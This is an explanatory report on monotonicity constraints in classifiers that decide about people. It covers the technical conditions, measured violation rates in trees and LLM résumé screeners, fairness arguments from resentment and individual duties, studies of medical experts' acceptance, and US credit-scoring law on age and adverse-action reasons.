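# Monotonicity Constraints in Classifiers That Decide About People: Justification, Methods and Accuracy Cost

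## What is a monotone classifier, and how do ordinary ones break the rule?

A monotone classifier is a machine-learning model that never gives a person a lower score because one of that person's merits improved while everything else stayed the same. Lenders, employers and universities use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place, and most applicants would assume that a higher income can't count against them when they apply for a loan. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. A developer who wants it has to impose a monotonicity constraint, a rule that the model's score may only rise (or only fall) when a given input rises and all other inputs stay fixed. Statisticians have used such constraints for decades, mainly to keep models from fitting noise. More recently, people have become interested in using them to make decisions defensible to those affected, which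 raises the questions of what a constraint really justifies and how much it reduces accuracy.

### The condition

A classifier of this kind first turns what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in the job, into a score, often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. It then compares the score with a threshold to reach a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) writes the decision as 1 if the estimated probability exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on how much risk of a wrong decision the lender accepts.

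Monotonicity is a condition on the score. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, single out one input, *z*, and lump all the others together as *x*. The model *f* satisfies a constraint on *z* if, for every *x* and every *z*,

*f*(*x*, *z* + *d*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *d* > 0.

This condition is demanding because the inequality must hold for every *x*, including combinations of the other inputs that no applicant has ever had. Satisfying it on the training data is therefore not enough. The condition is weak in another respect, because ≥ allows the score to stay the same as *z* increases, over part of its range or all of it. Even a model that gives everyone the same score is monotone. For an input that should count against a person, such as missed payments, the inequality is reversed.

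Here, "all else equal" (or *ceteris paribus*) means holding *x* fixed. One rule of thumb that people bring to such decisions, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, is that someone with a higher income than mine should, all else equal, have a better chance of the loan. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, also define a strong version, in which the score must not fall as income rises, whatever happens to the other inputs. Taken literally, that would make income the only input that matters, since two applicants with the same income would have to get the same score. Papers on monotonicity almost always use the all-else-equal version.

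Most models that decide about people need monotonicity constraints on only some inputs. In a lending model, higher income may clearly favor the applicant, while the purpose of the loan has no natural order from worse to better. Constraining some inputs to be monotone and leaving the rest free is called partial monotonicity.

With several constrained inputs, it is easier to compare pairs of people. Two applicants form a comparable pair if one is at least as good as the other on every constrained input and equal on the rest. A violation is a comparable pair in which the better-placed person gets the lower score. Potharst and Feelders (2002), in *Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints*, give the example of an employer who selects on a series of test results. Under a monotone rule, B cannot get the job while A does not if A did at least as well as B on every test. They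 also point out that ruling out violations is equivalent to the one-input-at-a-time condition. B's results can be changed into A's one test at a time, and if the score never falls at any step, A's score cannot be lower than B's.

Many pairs are not comparable. If one applicant earns more and the other has been longer in the job, a constraint on both inputs permits either ranking. The share of comparable pairs varies widely between data sets. *Nearest Neighbour Classification with Monotonicity Constraints* (Duivesteijn and Feelders, 2008) reports that 72% of all pairs were comparable in an Australian credit-approval data set with four inputs, and 7% in a diabetes data set with eight.

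### From monotone scores to monotone decisions

If a classifier's scores are monotone and the lender applies a single cut-off, the decisions are monotone too. Suppose A is better placed than B and the lender approves B. B's score is above the cut-off and A's is at least as high, so the lender approves A too.

The argument fails if A and B can face different cut-offs. Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.60 from people who earn more than 50,000 and 0.50 from everyone else. An applicant whose income rises from 49,000 to 51,000, and whose score rises with it from 0.55 to 0.57, loses the loan. Cut-offs that depend on something outside the model, such as which branch handles the file, can cause a similar problem, because a strict branch may refuse a better-placed applicant while a lenient one approves a worse-placed applicant. Cut-offs that vary only with an unconstrained input do not cause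 this problem within a comparable pair, because the two people share that input and therefore the cut-off.

Later processing steps also need to be checked for monotonicity. Rounding scores into bands keeps their order, apart from creating ties, but sending different people through different models may not. Suppose a lender uses one model for applicants with a past default and another for applicants without one. Even if each model is monotone in income and the other constrained inputs, an applicant may get a lower score when an old default drops off their record and they move to the second model.

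### The law-school example

Wang and Gupta show how easily an ordinary model violates monotonicity. From a data set of 27,234 law students, they used 19,064 to train several models to predict who would pass the bar exam, based only on undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the law-school admission test. They imagined a law school using the predictions to guide admissions or scholarships. Because there are only two inputs, the model's output can be plotted for every possible applicant, which makes violations visible.

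The neural network was small, with two layers. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it gave one with a grade average of 2.7 a higher score than one with 3.5. At a grade average of 2.5, it ranked an LSAT score of 10 above a score of 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, also gave some students lower scores for better grades or better test results. Even a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds the curves together, broke the rule on grades. With constraints on both inputs, the same additive model had no violations and about the same accuracy.

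### Where violations come from

Even with nineteen thousand cases and only two inputs, some combinations of grades and test scores are rare. A flexible model overfits there, matching the chance outcomes of a few students. Wang and Gupta found a starker example in a data set of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind on their payments. An unconstrained model fit the noisy averages of that small group and predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months overdue than among people two or three months overdue.

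A classifier can break the rule even without noise in its training data. Potharst and Feelders note that standard tree-learning algorithms generally produce non-monotone trees even from data that contain no violations. Sharma and Wehrheim give a toy example with five loan applicants, in which the size of the loan never falls as income or contract length rises. They draw a decision tree that classifies all five correctly. For an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars, this tree predicts a high loan if the contract length is 9 and a medium loan if it is 10. The branch responsible covers short contracts with incomes of 30,000 dollars or more, and the data could not correct it because none of the five applicants falls there.

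Clean, plentiful data can also mislead a model when an input means different things for different people. Wang and Gupta imagine a large, good university that gives every student a 2.7. Students with a 2.7 average will then succeed more often than students with a slightly higher one, and a model that isn't told which university each student attended will score the 2.7 higher.

Biased past decisions can also make a model break the rule. In another of Wang and Gupta's illustrations, a model uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly their résumé will be rated. The best-fitting curve dips in two places. The dip among candidates with little experience is overfitting. The dip among candidates with a great deal of experience comes from age discrimination in the training ratings, so further years of work count against older candidates. The two dips look alike on a graph, but more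 data of the same kind would smooth out the overfitting while making the model reproduce the discrimination more faithfully.

Past decisions can also reverse a relation even when no one is prejudiced. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied 435 patients from a British bladder-cancer trial in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. The cancer came back in 45% of patients at the mildest tumour stage and in 28% at the next stage up, the opposite of what doctors expect. The most likely reason is that sicker patients received more aggressive treatment, though the data could not confirm this. A lender that gave its riskiest customers smaller loans could see the same reversal in its default records.

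### How often it happens

Published violation rates measure different things. Sharma and Wehrheim counted models with at least one violation. They trained eight standard algorithms on ten public data sets and searched each of the 80 resulting models for a counterexample. Their own search method found counterexamples in 66 models, and two simpler methods found them in nine more, so at least 75 of the 80 broke the rule. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, failed on at least eight of the ten data sets. It gives each input a single weight, and a weight with the wrong sign breaks the rule for everyone. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the expected directions partly from their own assumptions about each domain, so some of these violations may reflect real relations that run the other way.

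A model that breaks monotonicity in one place is a much smaller problem than one that breaks it for every third person. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring how often violations occur. It reports a check of ten tree-based models at 10,000 random points each, in which 0.6% to 35% of points broke monotonicity, depending on the model. Many of these points describe people who are unlikely to exist, so the figures do not translate directly into a share of real applicants.

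Abbas and colleagues took data from real patients, made one of seven risk factors worse by one step, changed nothing else and checked whether the predicted risk of recurrence fell. In an unconstrained model built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, it fell in 47.5% of these tests. For one factor, the presence of a flat, high-grade form of the cancer, it fell in 90%. The reversed pattern in the patient records explains much of this but not all. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, as expected, but the predicted risk still fell in about a fifth of the tests on that factor. Logistic regression did little better overall, with the predicted risk falling in 41% of tests.

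The metrics that developers usually check may not reveal any of this. Work on loan default, such as the benchmark *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), often uses two of them, AUC and the Brier score. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (such as a borrower who defaulted) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too high. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so probabilities that are too high or too low worsen the score even when the ranking is right.

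Both measures average over the people in the data, but a violation concerns how the prediction for one person would change if a single input changed. In the cancer study, the unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.718 and the constrained one 0.723, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correcting the size of the predicted probabilities did not fix the reversed directions.

### Language models that read résumés and loan files

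Employers increasingly give résumés to large language models, which read free text and have no fixed list of inputs to constrain. These models can still be tested by adding a qualification to a résumé and seeing how the score changes. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, did this for 14 jobs in India with four openly available models. They started with a résumé that met every requirement of the job, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, and had each model score every version 20 times. The table shows the results of changing a single qualification, with scores from 0 to 100. They also asked each model simply to shortlist or reject résumés, and the table gives the score cut-off that best reproduced those decisions. It reports how well the cut-off did so as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on shortlisted and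 rejected résumés.

| Model | Jobs where the score rose after an addition | Jobs where the score fell after a removal | Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 79% | 86% | 53 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 79% | 73 | 78% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 57% | 79% | 56 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 100% | 73 | 80% |

The remaining jobs include those where the score stayed the same, so not all of them are violations. Direct evidence of marking down comes from the estimated effect of each qualification, which Roy and colleagues report for two of the jobs. Four of the 48 estimates have the wrong sign. Experience with a hospital information system lowered a hospital manager applicant's score by 1.8 points with MiniMax-M3 and by 0.6 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. Removing evidence of automated testing raised a software engineer's score by 2.0 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro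 and by 0.7 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. So language models do sometimes mark a person down for an added qualification, but these effects are small and reported without margins of error. About a fifth of the judgments by the human experts who checked the résumés also went against the intended order.

The last two columns of the table show that no single cut-off on the score comes close to reproducing the shortlist answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. When an employer asks such a model for a yes or no, the model is not applying a cut-off to its score, so even a perfectly monotone score would not guarantee monotone answers.

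Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of résumés in which one had strictly more relevant qualifications than the other. They asked each model to pick the better candidate or abstain. When the résumés differed by one qualification, the success rate ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending partly on which model had written the résumés. Most failures were abstentions. For the median model, only 7% of errors were choices of the weaker candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the weaker candidate in about three pairs in a thousand, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in roughly one pair in six.

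Comparing résumés side by side also introduces a bias from the order in which they appear. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

A merit can count against a candidate in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) measured how individual sentences in that reasoning shifted a model's recommendation on whether to interview someone for an IT job. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, such as "So maybe he's too senior", were among those that shifted the recommendation most strongly against an interview. The experiment varied the reasoning, not the résumé, so it doesn't measure how often models violate monotonicity.

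There seems to be no equivalent 2025 or 2026 test for loan files. The nearest is in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), where researchers asked a language model for mortgage decisions and checked whether the average approval rate rose with the applicant's credit score. The average can rise even if a higher score hurts some applicants, as long as it helps more of them. To catch those cases, someone would have to raise the credit score in a single file, leave the rest unchanged and ask the model again.

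## Why does monotonicity help to justify a decision to the person it affects?

If a classifier is monotone, nobody can validly complain that they would have done better with a worse record. *Prior Knowledge in Economic Applications of Data Mining* (Feelders, 2000), a short paper on decision trees, is an early source for the idea that this matters to the people affected. Feelders wrote that monotonicity may be important "with a view toward explaining and justifying decisions", and that many models for selection decisions absolutely require it.

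The paper doesn't argue the point. In its one experiment, on house prices, the monotone trees were smaller and so easier to read, but a readable rule can still be hard to defend. Two years later, Potharst and Feelders came a little closer to giving a reason. In their bank example, a client whose income, education and criminal record are all at least as good as another client's may expect at least as large a loan. Two later papers try to explain why a bank should meet that expectation.

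### Resentment

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, start from how a refusal looks to the person who receives it. They divide what a model could know about someone into protected attributes such as race or gender, inputs with a clear better and worse such as a test score, and inputs on which the designer would rather not pass judgment, such as years in the current job. They then define two kinds of resentment:

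- Class resentment arises when a person would have had a higher score with the same record but a different protected attribute.
- Score resentment arises when a person would have had a higher score with a worse record.

Cole and Williamson call a scoring rule monotonically fair if no possible person could complain that they would have scored higher in a different demographic group or with worse qualifications. To get such a rule, a developer leaves the protected attributes out of the model and puts a monotonicity constraint on every input that has a clear better and worse.

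Score resentment covers a complaint about another person ("she got in with lower marks than mine") and a complaint about the rule itself ("I would have got in if I had done worse"). If everyone faces the same cut-off, monotonicity makes both complaints false. The complaint about the rule matters beyond hurt feelings because a rule that rewards worse records gives people a reason to hide their merits. Cole and Williamson trained one law-school model without monotonicity constraints and penalized it for unequal average predictions for men and women. When the penalty was large, students could often have improved their chances by reporting a lower LSAT score.

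Two other examples are an employer rejecting a candidate as overqualified and a lender rejecting a borrower for asking for less money. The first shows that the argument depends heavily on agreement about what counts as a merit. An employer who expects overqualified people to leave within months would deny that the extra qualifications make them better candidates for the job.

Resentment is also an uncertain basis for a justification, because people can resent a reasonable refusal and can't resent an unreasonable one they never find out about. The argument needs an account of when resentment is warranted.

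### Duties to individuals

Wang and Gupta justify the constraint with two norms, "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". They describe their approach as deontological, meaning that it concerns rules about how one may treat a person. Most statistical fairness measures are consequentialist. They compare overall results between groups, and those results can look fine even if the model lowers some people's scores for having a better record.

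Wang and Gupta describe such norms as prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them. The idea fits the all-else-equal condition quite well. A merit must count in a person's favor, or at least not against them, when nothing else differs, but other differences between two people can outweigh it.

Many of Wang and Gupta's examples are norms that have little to do with prediction. A fine for illegal parking should not shrink the longer the car stays, a babysitter should not earn less for working more hours, and an emergency room may want to treat whichever of two otherwise similar patients has waited longer. The norm's basis matters when the data conflict with it. Wang and Gupta accept that a constraint may lower measured accuracy if the data are biased, as when raters mark down older candidates' résumés. If an employer owes it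 to candidates not to hold experience against them, that loss of accuracy is no reason to drop the constraint.

The principle "favor the less fortunate" justifies a decision by need rather than merit. Wang and Gupta apply it to a website where donors choose school projects to fund. Their constraint ensures that a project from a poorer school never scores below an otherwise identical project from a richer one. The richer school can be told that the other school needed the money more, but not that its own project was worse.

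The two norms, rewarding merit and helping people in need, can require opposite constraints on the same input. A lender treats a higher income as a merit, while a scholarship fund may treat a lower income as a reason to help. The mathematics doesn't determine which direction is right, so whoever imposes the constraint has to justify its direction separately.

### What the constraint leaves open

Both arguments apply only to comparable pairs, which are often a minority: 2,217 of 7,021 pairs among the 119 houses in Feelders's data. A simple calculation shows how quickly the share can fall. If there are *k* constrained inputs, all independent of one another and without ties, the chance that two random people are comparable is

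2 × (1/2)^*k*.

That is one in two for two inputs, one in 64 for seven and one in 512 for ten. In practice, people who do well on one input often do well on others, which makes more pairs comparable.

Unconstrained inputs can reduce the number of comparable pairs much further, because two people have to match on them exactly. Cole and Williamson constrained seven inputs in a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants, so a comparable pair had to match on the remaining 51. A refused applicant who points to a neighbor with a loan will therefore almost always find that the neighbor differs in some way that makes the constraint irrelevant.

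The constraint is more useful when an applicant complains about the rule itself. Every applicant can be compared with an otherwise identical one who earns less, so the lender can truthfully tell any applicant, however unusual, that a lower income would not have helped.

Monotonicity doesn't show that a lender should consider income in the first place. A hiring rule that favors taller people is monotone in height. Wang and Gupta take the inputs as given, and they acknowledge that using grades or standardized tests to allocate places raises ethical questions. Monotonicity also doesn't correct bad measurement. If one university grades more generously than another, its students have higher averages for the same work, and a monotone rule can carry that advantage into the decision.

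Monotonicity also doesn't determine how much weight each feature gets. A score that is 99 parts income and one part repayment history is monotone in both, and so is a score with the proportions reversed. Pointing to the constraint therefore doesn't answer an applicant who thinks that ten years of prompt payments should have counted for more.

A constrained input can end up with almost no weight. In the bladder-cancer study by Abbas and colleagues, monotonicity constraints on seven risk factors removed every violation. But tumour stage typically ranked 17th of 18 inputs in influence on the predictions, tumour grade 15th, and the flat, high-grade form of the cancer last. The model's accuracy came largely from the eleven unconstrained inputs. A worse stage never lowered a patient's predicted risk, but mostly because stage hardly affected the prediction.

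Unconstrained inputs can also bring back the penalty the constraint was meant to remove. Suppose an employer constrains years of experience but leaves the year of graduation free. A model trained on ratings that discriminate by age can still give older candidates lower scores because of their graduation year. This doesn't violate the constraint, which applies only when all else, including graduation year, is equal. Wang and Gupta accept that their method is completely effective only if the developer identifies and constrains all the relevant inputs.

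A monotone rule can still be very bad. It could refuse everyone, or approve anyone with an income above 200,000 and ignore everything else. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) train classifiers to respect orderings between particular people. A solution always exists because treating everyone alike satisfies any set of orderings. They distinguish fairness, which concerns how people fare relative to one another, from justice, which concerns whether the outcome was right. As an example, they cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit him without provocation but were doing the same to everyone else.

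### Similar treatment and merit

Two other principles could do some of the same work. One is that similar people should receive similar treatment, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalized in 2012. In a simple version, the scores of two people *u* and *v* must satisfy

|*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*),

where *D* measures how different the two people are in relevant respects.

Similar treatment limits the size of the gap between two scores but not its direction. Suppose *D* allows a gap of 0.01 for every $1,000 of income. A person's score may then fall from 0.60 to 0.55 when their income rises from $40,000 to $45,000. Monotonicity rules that out, but it allows a score to jump from 0.2 to 0.9 when income rises from $50,000 to $50,001, which similar treatment rules out. Cole and Williamson point out that an admissions system could treat similar students similarly while accepting mostly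 those with low test scores.

The principles also cover different pairs of people. Similar treatment applies most strongly to people who are alike, and the version used in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), a study of tools that predict reoffending, does not apply to dissimilar people. Monotonicity applies to any comparable pair, however different the two people are. It also requires less of the designer, who has to specify which values are better but not how different two people are. Since neither principle implies the other, a developer can impose both, and Cole and Williamson suggest doing so when some inputs are unconstrained.

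The other principle is meritocratic fairness, which *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) summarizes as "never favor a worse individual over a better one". "Better" means having a better expected outcome, such as a higher probability of repaying a loan. If applicant *u* is more likely to repay than applicant *v*, then *u* must be treated at least as well. This principle ranks nearly everyone, including people with different kinds of merit, so it resolves many complaints that monotonicity does not.

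Nobody can observe an expected outcome, so the lender has to estimate it, usually with the same kind of model it is trying to justify. An applicant can check that 45,000 is more than 40,000 but has no way to check that estimate.

The two orderings can also conflict. Wang and Gupta imagine a university that gives every student a 2.7. If its students are unusually good and the model has no data on who studied there, a 2.7 predicts more success than a 2.8. Meritocratic fairness then requires ranking a student with a 2.7 at least as high as one with a 2.8, while monotonicity requires the reverse. The student with the 2.8 would find the meritocratic ranking hard to accept, although it is more accurate given the information the model has.

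### What defenders reply

Wang and Gupta call monotonicity necessary and useful but "certainly not sufficient", and see it as one tool among many. They therefore concede most of the objections about relevance and measurement.

A good answer to the objection about crude rules is that developers train a monotone classifier to predict well within its constraints, and a constant score rarely predicts well. A lender can then use evidence of accuracy to defend the model as a whole, and monotonicity to assure each applicant that no merit counted against them. This answer works less well for inputs with tiny weights. The cancer model predicted about as well as its unconstrained counterpart while nearly ignoring tumour stage, so a developer who wants to tell people that a merit counts has to check that separately.

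Monotonicity also has the advantage of being a narrow constraint. A law school has to decide only that higher grades and higher LSAT scores are better, not how many LSAT points a tenth of a grade is worth. People may well agree on the first question while disagreeing on the second. Cole and Williamson suggest that developers could go further by asking experts which of two people should do better. Jung and colleagues tried something like this with 43 people, using records of criminal defendants. For each pair of defendants, a participant could require equal treatment, require that one be treated at least as well as the other, or require nothing. The participants' ideas of fairness varied a great deal, and so did how much those ideas conflicted with accurate prediction. A rule that settled the pairs monotonicity leaves open would therefore contradict some of these participants' views.

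Wang and Gupta add that the guarantee doesn't depend on the data. A classifier may score well on a measure of fairness between groups for last year's applicants and badly for this year's, but a monotone classifier stays monotone whoever applies. They also say the constraints are fairly easy to explain to laypeople. Their examples make this plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Evidence from medical experts

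The earliest of the acceptance studies, *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997), involved two neurologists. It used a program that learned short rules for spotting early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers on two screening tests. Without constraints, the program sometimes treated wrong answers as signs of health. One rule classed patients with more than five years of education as normal if they knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

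The researchers produced 16 lists of rules with monotonicity constraints and 16 without. They printed each list on a separate sheet and showed them in random order to each neurologist, who rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Average rating without constraints | Average rating with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who had worked on the project for about a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
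| Neurologist with no connection to the project | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences are too large to put down to chance, and the ratings were more closely related to the number of violations than to the length of the rules. But the ratings came from only two people, one of whom knew that the project aimed to create comprehensible rules. The independent neurologist was still unwilling to use even the constrained lists. One of those lists classes anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they do on the tests. This rule is monotone, but a doctor might understandably not want to follow it.

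*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) made the same comparison for dementia screening and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use the rules learned with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others.

A more recent study found no such preference. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect a patient's chance of surviving ten years, other things being equal. Where most of the five agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed the input further with their main clinical collaborator. They built the resulting nine constraints, including ones on age, cancer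 stage and other illnesses, into a boosted-tree model.

They then ran a blind test in which six clinicians each assessed 36 patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw two bar charts, one from the constrained model and one from the unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five inputs that mattered most to the prediction and how far each had pushed it up or down. The clinicians didn't know how the models differed and had to pick the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so there was no sign of an overall preference. They were also no more confident when they chose it.

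Vallon and colleagues emphasize another result, that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' explanations for a patient differed more (*p* = 0.031). This suggests that clinicians can sometimes tell the models apart, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 216 choices between models trained on only 400 patients each.

The different formats may explain why the studies disagree. A neurologist reading a list of rules can see that one of them treats a wrong answer as a good sign. A bar chart for one patient shows what contributed to that patient's prediction, but not how the prediction would change if the cancer were one stage worse, so it would not reveal most violations. If this is right, experts object to violations they can see, and a monotone model will not seem more acceptable to people who see only its output for a single case.

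### Evidence from applicants

Researchers do not seem to have asked refused applicants whether monotonicity makes a decision easier to accept. The participants in the acceptance studies were all medical experts, who would use the model rather than be subject to its decisions.

In the closest research on lending, Saxena and colleagues asked bystanders to rate the fairness of three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. The participants, 200 people recruited online in the United States and then another 1,800, generally rated the proportional division fairest. None of the options gave more money to the applicant with the worse rate, so the experiment couldn't show how strongly people object to violations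 of monotonicity. But it does show that people see large differences in fairness between rules that all satisfy it.

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) put participants in the position of people subject to a model's decisions and let them try to improve their qualifications. The researchers varied how fairly the model treated different groups, not whether it was monotone. In two experiments, they found no reliable effect of group fairness on participants' willingness to improve their qualifications or to keep dealing with the model.

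## What does the law on lending, hiring and admissions ask for?

None of the main US or EU rules on lending, hiring and admissions requires a classifier to be monotone in a person's merits. The closest is a US rule on how credit scores may treat age, which concerns only that input and a single age cutoff. The rules that require lenders to explain a refusal don't mention monotonicity, but a monotone model makes them easier to follow.

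### Age in US credit scoring

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added age, race and other characteristics, along with an exception for statistical scoring. *15 U.S.C. § 1691* (OpenJurist) allows a lender to use age in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system doesn't give an elderly applicant's age "a negative factor or value".

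Regulation B fills in the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for it, publishes an official commentary, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* turns the statute's phrase into a comparison. A scoring system has to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favorably as younger ones. If it awards points by age group, older applicants must get at least as many points as the most favored younger group. Three invented scorecards show how this differs from monotonicity:

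| Age | Scorecard A | Scorecard B | Scorecard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 30–44 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 45–61 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 62 and over | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Do points never fall with age? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it meet the age rule? | Yes | Yes | No |

Scorecard A takes 15 points from people when they turn 30, and the age rule allows it. Scorecard C fails because its oldest group gets fewer points than people aged 45 to 61, even though it gets more than everyone younger than that. If *s* and *t* are two ages and *x* is everything else in the file, the rule amounts to

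*f*(*x*, *t*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *s*) whenever *s* < 62 ≤ *t*.

This is the monotonicity inequality, restricted to pairs of ages on opposite sides of 62. A model whose score never falls with age always complies, but so do some models that are not monotone. The commentary does not compare two people who are both over 62. Under its wording, a scorecard could give 30 points at 65 and 25 at 75 if no younger group got more than 25, though a court might still treat the drop as a negative value.

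The commentary describes scorecards that add up points but doesn't discuss models in which the effect of age depends on the other inputs. For such models, the cautious reading is that the inequality must hold for every *x*. A lender could ensure this by raising each older applicant's score to the highest score the model would give the same file at any age under 62, then checking that the adjusted system is still statistically sound. An upward monotonicity constraint on age would also satisfy the inequality, but it would rule out differences among younger applicants that the law permits.

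The rule applies even if the older borrowers in a lender's data default more often. Like the duties Wang and Gupta describe, it holds whether or not it improves prediction.

It has a gap, however. Suppose a lender has one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone older. Because the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly, under the commentary the system doesn't count as scoring age. A 65-year-old could then get a lower score than a 25-year-old with an otherwise identical file. If the lender instead used a separate card for a narrow group of older people, it would have to ensure the system didn't count age against them as a class.

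When staff judge files individually instead of relying on a statistical score, they may consider age only as evidence about something else that bears on repayment, such as how long an applicant's earnings will last. In one of the commentary's examples, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down but might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter loan.

### Income and other merits

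Regulation B has no comparable rule for inputs that most people would call merits. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may generally consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. According to the commentary, a lender need not consider income at all.

A lender that considers income may not automatically discount it because it comes from a part-time job or a pension. The rule doesn't specify how a score must respond to the amount of income, so a model doesn't break it merely by scoring an applicant lower at $60,000 than at $50,000 with nothing else changed.

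### The duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to know why. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either send its reasons with the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty to give reasons also covers some other unfavorable decisions, such as revoking credit or worsening the terms of an existing account. The reasons must be specific.

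Regulation B adds that the statement must give the principal reason or reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the relevant passages. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. If it uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

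The commentary doesn't require a lender to describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice can therefore name a factor without explaining its direction, so a lender with a non-monotone model can comply. But the reasons must accurately describe what the model used. "Insufficient income" would be false if the model had lowered the applicant's score for earning too much, and the lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form when none of them is accurate.

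A monotonicity constraint on income would rule out that mistake. It would also serve one purpose of the notice, to help people improve their credit. Advice to raise an income or pay down a debt is of little use if following it might lower the score. But the constraint doesn't identify the principal reasons, and computing them from a complex model is a separate problem.

### Do the circulars on complex models still stand?

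According to the 2022 circular, lenders that use complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders to give specific, accurate reasons, and they may not use a model that is too opaque for them to do so. A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), covered the proper use of sample forms.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both credit circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave general reasons for withdrawing dozens of documents, including a wish to reduce compliance burdens. It didn't single out either credit circular as wrong, and it said that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

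A trade article suggesting that the CFPB has since changed its position probably gives the wrong date for the 2022 circular. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, saying that lenders remain responsible for giving specific reasons when they use machine learning. The description closely matches the 2022 circular, down to the word "uninterpretable", and both are numbered 03. The CFPB's newsroom doesn't list a 2026 circular, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't list the April 2026 changes to Regulation B either.

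Circulars only interpret the duty to give reasons, so the answer matters less than it might seem. The duty itself comes from the Act and from a section of Regulation B that the April changes did not alter, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. The Center is a consumer group that strongly opposes those changes.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

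Before July 21, 2026, Regulation B recognized the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory without intent to discriminate. Suppose a lender's model gave higher scores for long residence at one address, and the lender therefore refused many more applicants from one ethnic group. The lender would have needed to show that the practice met a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Making the model monotone in years of residence would not have been a defense, because the test concerned effects on groups.

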